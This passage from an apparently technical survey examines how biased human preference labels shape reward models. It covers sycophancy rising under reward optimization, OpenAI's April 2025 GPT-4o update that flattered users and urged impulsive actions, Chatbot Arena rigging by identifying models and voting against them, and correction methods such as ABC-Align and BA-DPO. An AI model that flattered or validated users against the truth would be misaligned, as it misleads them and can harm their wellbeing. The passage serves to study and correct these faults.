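The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, introduced earlier, also gives the size of the change that such a tilt causes during policy training. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let p be the probability that the model endorses the belief before preference training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its endorsing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, where r is the learned reward. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity used here, so their β grows with the strength of optimization.) If training reaches the ideal policy, the probability of endorsing changes by exactly

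p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

The numerator is the covariance between endorsing the belief and e^(r/β) under the original model, so its sign determines whether endorsement rises or falls. If the original model never endorses the belief, p is 0 and so is the change. When optimization is weak, the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between answers that endorse the belief and answers that correct it.

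That difference comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the difference equals the average log-odds that labelers choose the endorsing answer. It can be negative even if labelers favor the endorsing answer on most mixed pairs. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time on 90% of mixed pairs and 5% of the time on the other 10%. The log-odds are 0.20 and −2.94, and their weighted average is −0.11, so the learned reward favors correction.

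In the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a 53% share instead of 50% gives a reward gap of 0.12. Suppose the endorsing answers have the 53% share and the original model endorses the false belief 20% of the time. The middle column of the table shows how often the model endorses it after training if the two kinds of answer differ only by this 0.12 in reward. The last column shows the same case, except that 1% of the correcting answers are outstanding and have a reward of 1.

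| β (smaller means stronger optimization) | Endorses, uniform gap | Endorses, with a few outstanding corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 73% | almost 0% |

If the reward gap is uniform, a 3-point tilt in the labels can turn an occasional fault into the model's usual behavior. If a few corrections score exceptionally well, the average reward still favors endorsing by 0.11, and weak optimization still makes the fault slightly worse. Strong optimization removes the fault because e^(r/β) gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are a few flattering ones instead, strong optimization can make the fault worse.

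Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N answers, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. If rewards differ only by a fixed gap in favor of answers that endorse the belief, an endorsing answer wins whenever the sample contains one. At N = 16, this raises the endorsement rate from 20% to 97%, however small the gap. If rewards also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.12 raises the rate only to between 23% and 24%. The effect of a small bias therefore depends on what else affects the reward.

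Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in public reward models. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The tilt was positive, meaning the endorsing answers scored higher, on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-N with a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

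The experiment supports the link from reward to behavior, which is close to automatic when the same reward model picks the answers. It does not test whether labelers' biases reach the reward model, which can acquire a bias its labelers never had. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two forms of it, giving answers that fit the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, repeating mistakes and slanting feedback toward what the user liked both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

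### The labeler's state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labelers under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, which would be another source of systematic error. The strain could come from preference work itself, when prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or from safety labeling that the same people do for the same employer.

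Their argument is mathematically sound under its assumptions, but its inputs are invented for illustration. If strain affected 10% of the labels instead of 20%, and moved each affected choice by 10 points instead of 15, the tilt would be 1 point and the reward gap 0.04. No one has measured how strongly preference labelers' judgments are correlated within a workplace.

The empirical evidence comes from related jobs. Research and press reports document psychological strain, high workloads and little support among content moderators and safety labelers. Direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses is limited, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that they have none showing a change of state in such labelers. The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found could reflect changing moods or carelessness, and they do not show a common direction.

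The hypothesis predicts that labelers' preference for validating responses will grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing content, and that models trained on their labels will become warmer mainly on prompts about distress, not on neutral questions. Only the companies hold the records needed to test the first prediction. Outsiders can test the second, but the same pattern could appear if a company made its model comforting on purpose. The hypothesis would lose support if label patterns stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

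### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

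The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

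Adding user ratings to a primary reward can reverse a model's incentives without any change in the labels, even if each signal looks useful when tested alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.10 below a frank one, and user ratings score it 0.30 above. The frank answer leads by 0.02 if the primary reward has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.02 if that share falls to 70%.

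The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and appeared to like it. Such trials rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users reward flattery in training data, they will probably reward it in the trial too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned in 2019 that evaluating a model with the people who labeled its training data is "perilous". Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

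The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still behave badly, but weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. It published no experiment that removed only the user ratings, no weights for the reward signals and no estimate of how strongly the ratings favored agreement. Its statement that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift" is a judgment by people who could see the internal data, and outsiders cannot check it.

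Context can also make models more sycophantic without any change in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Votes on model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena also uses user votes to rank models publicly. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A Bradley-Terry fit to the votes then gives each model a score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) tested how few votes need to be removed to change the order.

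Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the score gap between two models. It then removes the votes that help the leader most and refits all the scores. Because the final fit is exact, every reversal it reports is real, but it can miss reversals that smaller sets of votes would cause. The table shows how many removals were enough to change first place. Two sports datasets serve as a comparison.

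| Ranking | Judge | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
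| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. An upset like this has a large influence for the same reason that a surprising label does in reward learning. Huang and colleagues showed the two comparisons to another language model, which rated both votes as atypical, but an atypical vote can be sincere.

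These numbers reflect close races more than bad votes. A model that wins half of 1,000 votes could easily have won 16 more or fewer by chance, so a lead that depends on two votes means little. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile, even though game results contain no labeling errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But the version judged by a language model was also among the most robust, so expert judging cannot be the whole explanation. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

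Min and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million, or about 0.02%, could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, but a separate 2025 study led by Yangsibo Huang found that an attacker can accurately tell which model wrote an answer and then vote for or against it every time. That team proposed authentication, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious votes. Careless voting can also distort rankings. In a case study by Zhao and colleagues (2025), replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. These studies show how vulnerable a leaderboard is, but none of their figures estimates how many real votes are dishonest.

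### What observation cannot prove

A bias in the labels can look exactly like a real preference, as the two-worlds example showed. Regressions such as the one by Sharma and colleagues narrow the possibilities by comparing responses that match on other measured features. They cannot account for unmeasured features, and when a language model measures the features, its biases affect the result. The misconception test avoids this problem because its facts are known, but questions of tone, tact or moral advice have no known correct answers to check against.

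*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if the true reward is known for every response in a fixed test set, no score on that set can distinguish a reward model that has lost a bias from one that has replaced it with another. This is because training moves the policy toward responses that may be rare in the test set. In the paper's experiment, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Detecting the substitution required measuring several features of the model's responses after training.

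## Correcting bias with trusted labels or a model of the bias

A developer needs outside information to remove a bias that cannot be detected from the labels alone. This information can be a small set of comparisons with trusted labels, or a decision that some feature, such as length, should not affect the score.

### Measuring the error on checked pairs

Prediction-powered estimation combines many cheap labels, which can come from a language model or crowdworkers, with a few trusted ones. *ABC-Align* traces the method to 2023 work by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The developer pays trusted people to label a random sample of pairs, measures the cheap labels' error on that sample, and subtracts it from the estimate based on all the cheap labels.

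Suppose the earlier padding example extends to thousands of prompts. Unbiased labelers would choose the concise answer on 62% of the pairs, but the cheap labelers choose it on only 38%.

1. On 10,000 pairs, the cheap labels favor the concise answer 38% of the time.
2. On another 200 pairs, which have both kinds of label, the trusted labels favor it 63% of the time and the cheap labels 40%.
3. The cheap labels are therefore 23 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 38 + 23 = 61%.

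The trusted labels alone would give an estimate of 63%. The corrected estimate is lower because the untrusted labels suggest that concise answers happened to do slightly better in the 200 checked pairs than in the rest.

The precision of the result depends on how closely the two labels on a pair go together. Suppose both favor the concise answer on 37% of pairs and both favor the padded one on 37%. On 25% only the trusted label favors the concise answer, and on 1% only the cheap label does. The trusted label minus the cheap one then has a variance of 0.26 − 0.24² = 0.20, and the variance of the corrected estimate is

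0.20/200 + 0.24/10,000

This gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 trusted labels alone. The gain is small because subtracting the cheap labels also brings in their noise. A partial adjustment does better:

trusted share + λ · (cheap share on the 10,000 pairs − cheap share on the checked pairs)

The bracketed term is zero on average, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting λ = 1 gives the 61% above. The best λ here is 0.56, which gives 62% with a standard error of 2.8 points. This is as precise as an estimate from about 290 trusted labels alone.

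Even with unlimited cheap labels, the standard error would still be 2.8 points. Halving that would take four times as many trusted labels. To train a reward model this way, the developer replaces the three shares with three average losses and minimizes the result.

### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

ABC-Align allows a biased estimate. At each training step, it computes one gradient from the trusted labels, one from the cheap labels on the same pairs, and one from the cheap labels on other pairs, then adds them with weights a, 1 − a − b and b. If the cheap labels have bias B, the mixture has bias (1 − a)B. Prediction-powered methods set a = 1, which removes the bias but leaves the variance described above.

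With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + v)

where v is the lowest variance possible with a = 1. The same formula applies to the preference share, where √v is 2.8 points. The table keeps v fixed and shows the typical error (root mean square) for different biases.

| Bias of the cheap labels | Best a | Error, cheap labels alone | Error, full correction | Error, best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
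| 1 point | 0.11 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 points | 0.34 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 points | 0.76 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 24 points | 0.99 | 24.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Partial correction helps most when the bias is at most a few points. But checking 200 pairs measures the bias only to within about 3 points, so a developer often couldn't tell which row applies. ABC-Align tunes a and b during training, using products of gradients from two halves of the trusted batch. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

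The guarantee bounds the gradient of the true loss, which is zero where training on perfect labels would stop. After T steps, the gradient's average squared length is at most a term of order 1/T, plus the average squared error of the best fixed a and b, plus a term of order 1/√T. Judged by this bound, ABC-Align therefore does at least as well in the long run as the best fixed unbiased mixture. The proof assumes that every step draws fresh trusted labels, but real training reuses a small set many times, and the theorem does not cover the error from having so few.

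In the 20-feature simulation introduced earlier, the learner had 50 trusted pairs and 5,000 pairs labeled by the biased teacher. The bias strength μ ranged from 0 to 1, with 25 trials per level. When μ was at most 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the teacher's labels alone and beat the methods that remove all the bias. Most of the gain came on pairs with small reward gaps. As μ rose, the controller gave more weight to the trusted labels and accuracy fell gradually. The test covers only mild bias. If the bias is at right angles to the true weights, the teacher misorders about 7% of pairs even at μ = 1.

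A test on real preference data used weaker reward models as teachers and kept the original labels on 5% of the pairs as the trusted set. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Teacher's agreement with the original labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
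| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but its theory does not explain the result in the last row, where the teacher was an untrained model. This teacher's labels agreed with the original labels only at chance level, yet it apparently added 5 points to the accuracy. The second-best teacher also produced a better result than the best one. Some of the gain may therefore come from smoother training or luck. The held-out labels share any bias in the trusted ones, so the test can't show whether the method recovers what people really want.

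### When most of the labels are false

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant's *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017) covers a harder case, in which only a fraction α of a dataset comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. If α is below one half, no algorithm can guarantee the right answer, because the bad data can look like a genuine dataset that supports a different answer. But if the good data do not vary too much, an algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to right. A small verified sample can then be used to identify that answer.

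The theory is not specific to preferences, but it suggests a way to use a small number of trusted labels. Suppose 30% of labelers are honest, 40% favor padding and 30% favor flattery, and the reward model has 1,000 features. Fifty trusted labels can't determine 1,000 weights, but they may be enough to choose among three candidate reward models. If one candidate predicts that the concise answer wins 62% of the time and another predicts 38%, about 45 trusted labels are enough to identify the right one with 95% probability. Estimating the win rate itself with a standard error of 2 points would take about 590.

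This approach helps much less when every labeler has the same bias, because there is no honest group whose labels could put the true reward on the list. If up to 39% of the labels can be arbitrary, as the padding example requires, the observed 38% is consistent with any true share from 0% to 62%, so the untrusted labels do very little to narrow down the true share.

### Naming the feature that labelers overrate

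A developer without trusted labels can instead state what form the bias takes. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each labeler k a bias parameter θₖ for a feature f that the developer names, such as whether an answer is the longer one. The DPO loss becomes

−log σ( d + θₖ·[f(y_w) − f(y_l)] )

where d is the policy's implied reward gap between winner and loser. This is the model of systematic bias defined at the start, with a separate strength for each labeler. If θₖ is 1 and the policy is indifferent between the answers, a label has weight 0.27 when the winner has the feature and 0.73 when only the loser has it. Two answers that both have the feature, or both lack it, keep the ordinary weight of 0.5.

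The votes determine how these parameters differ between labelers, provided that overlapping comparisons connect the labelers, but they don't determine the parameters' overall level. Adding an amount c to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtracting c from every θₖ, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, which is another form of the two-worlds problem. The developer therefore has to choose the level, either by keeping the reference policy's rate of the feature or by setting a target rate such as one half.

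Ferrara and colleagues start training from the reference policy with every θₖ at zero, and in their experiments the bias parameters then absorb most of the shared bias instead of the policy. The loss does not require this split, so it depends on how training proceeds. If each of m labelers has a separate parameter, the average of these parameters moves m times more slowly than one shared parameter would, so the policy learns more of the bias. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a shared average, with or without individual deviations.

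In one test of the method, each answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and 60 simulated labelers favored certain names. Another test used MultiPref, which has real labels from 227 people, and treated answer length as the bias. The table shows results with a single shared parameter for each feature.

| Model | Outcome | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
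| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Signs with a woman's name | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Signs with a name common among Black Americans | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Signs with a woman's name | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Signs with a name common among Black Americans | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Average length in tokens | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Average length in tokens | 310 | 378 | 344 |

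The simulated labelers follow the equation that the method fits, so the results on names show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The race-coded bias was harder to remove from the smaller model because a third of the labelers had the opposite bias. Their votes partly canceled the majority's, so the fitted parameter was too small.

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening on MultiPref, but nobody knows how much it should have removed. Ferrara and colleagues judge this by how much better the policy predicts held-out labels on pairs that differ in length than on other pairs. In the smaller model, that advantage fell from 13 points under DPO to between 0 and 2 under BA-DPO. An unbiased policy could still show some advantage, since longer answers are sometimes better. The reference policy may also already have part of the bias, because they first trained it on the answers that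 most labelers had chosen.

Length-controlled objectives account for length in the loss. R-DPO, one of the baselines in these tests, aims for the policy that DPO would learn if each token reduced the reward by a fixed amount. At 0.005 per token, an answer that is 200 tokens longer needs one more point of reward to make up for its length. This removed 77% of the added length in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, but it overcorrected. The policy predicted labels less well on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a preference for short answers. SamPO, another length correction, made the smaller model's answers longer than DPO did.

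### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues use rewritten answers both to measure biases and to create counterfactual examples that correct reward models. They take ordinary labeled pairs in which neither answer has a given feature and ask GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then train the reward model on new pairs in which the original chosen answer is preferred to the altered rejected answer. The answers in each new pair differ in quality as well as in the feature, which always appears in the worse one. The researchers also add examples from Chatbot Arena to limit other changes in the model.

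| Feature | Change in conflicts with the human majority, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Over all five features, conflicts fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The three smallest changes could be partly chance, because each is based on 100 pairs. The increases for lists and flattery are still consistent with overcorrection. The original reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did. Training them to penalize both moved them away from human preferences. Measuring the bias first would show which features need correcting.

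Each method rests on a judgment that the biased labels cannot confirm.

| Method | Information it adds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered estimation, ABC-Align | Trusted labels on a sample of pairs | The trusted labels are unbiased and the sample is representative |
| R-DPO | A fixed cost per token | Extra length deserves the same penalty on every prompt |
| BA-DPO | A named feature and a rate to aim for | The reference policy's rate, or the chosen target, is the right one |
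| Counterfactual pairs | Altered answers that always lose | Adding the feature never makes the worse answer the better one |

### Removing one bias can bring out another

Lamparth and colleagues object that suppressing a single feature often moves the problem elsewhere. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, averaged over four runs.

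| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to training pressure shifting from length to confidence. Cutting length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The experiment does not distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the model lost accuracy because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

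A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how such side effects arise. If each feature is measured in standard deviations, β is 0.1, and the learned reward gives length a weight of 0.1, then removing that weight shortens answers by 0.1/0.1 = 1 standard deviation. If, in the reference model's answers, length has a correlation of 0.5 with hedging and 0.3 with accuracy, then hedging falls by 0.5 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.3. Hedging falls in this version because the preference for length had been keeping it up, not because anything pushes harder toward confidence.

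The side effects depend on correlations in the reference model's answers, which may not appear in a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues use this in their proof by keeping the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changing only the reference model. Depending on the reference model, the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects.

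Their other evidence is more mixed. They tested a published length calibration on five reward models. On general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the prompts. But picking the best of several answers means comparing answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five models now favored shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. That drop is weak evidence that the calibration removed length where it was needed, because all five models still favored longer answers within these prompts. A study by Fein and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, provides a clearer case. Some reward models whose developers had balanced length in the training data came to favor shorter answers, and were then less likely to rank a correct,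 wordy solution above a wrong, concise one.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections. Five lowered true reward in at least one setting, and researchers reported an improvement after policy training or selection for 12 of the others. None of the evaluations covered enough other features to rule out substitution, though it may not have happened. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward with at least two reference models, then reporting length, confidence, flattery and correctness. Even these tests can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

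Ferrara and colleagues accept the objection for length corrections and add an example. At its published strength of 0.02 per token, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 58% in the reference policy and 62% under DPO. They argue that naming the feature in BA-DPO avoids this. Their results support this only for features the developer thinks to name. When they named only one of the two planted biases, the method removed part of that bias and left the other in the policy. They also did not measure confidence or factual accuracy, which the length penalty had harmed.

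### Who checks the trusted labels

Trusted labelers may share the bias they are supposed to correct. Suppose the experts in the padding example overrate padding half as much as the cheap labelers do. The experts would then choose the concise answer 50% of the time, and the corrected estimate would settle near 50% instead of 62%. If the experts shared the whole bias, the measured error would be zero and the cheap labels would appear accurate.

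Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a few annotators known to be unbiased to set the level that BA-DPO cannot learn from votes. The level has to be quite exact, because with β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 changes the policy's odds of producing the feature by a factor of e, about 2.7. Even measuring the level with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 400 labels on pairs that differ in the feature.

A trusted set cannot correct bias on a topic it doesn't cover. If a topic makes up 1% of comparisons, a random sample of 200 pairs contains two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Choosing clear-cut pairs, as with golden questions, causes a similar problem, because cheap labelers probably make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest. An attacker who can tell which pairs the developer will check can label those honestly and corrupt the others. The developer can prevent this by choosing the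 pairs after the cheap labels have arrived.

Even a representative sample of trusted labels doesn't fix the bias if the correction is too simple. In the earlier dataset, where the medical labels made up a fifth of the total and were all reversed, the better answer won 20% of the votes in medicine and 80% elsewhere. It should have won 80% in medicine too, so the cheap labels were 12 points too low on average. Adding 12 points everywhere gives 32% in medicine, which still ranks the worse answer first, and 92% elsewhere, which is too high. If 40 of the 200 trusted pairs are medical, they can be used to estimate the better answer's share of the medical votes with a standard error of about 6 points, small enough to reveal the reversal easily. But the developer has to suspect that medicine is different, or use a correction flexible enough to detect the difference.

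New answers also need trusted labels as training changes what the model produces. The reinforcement-learning version of ABC-Align has a trusted source score new answers at every step. This was easy in the experiment because the tasks were school mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. For questions of tone or tact, people would have to keep judging new answers throughout training.
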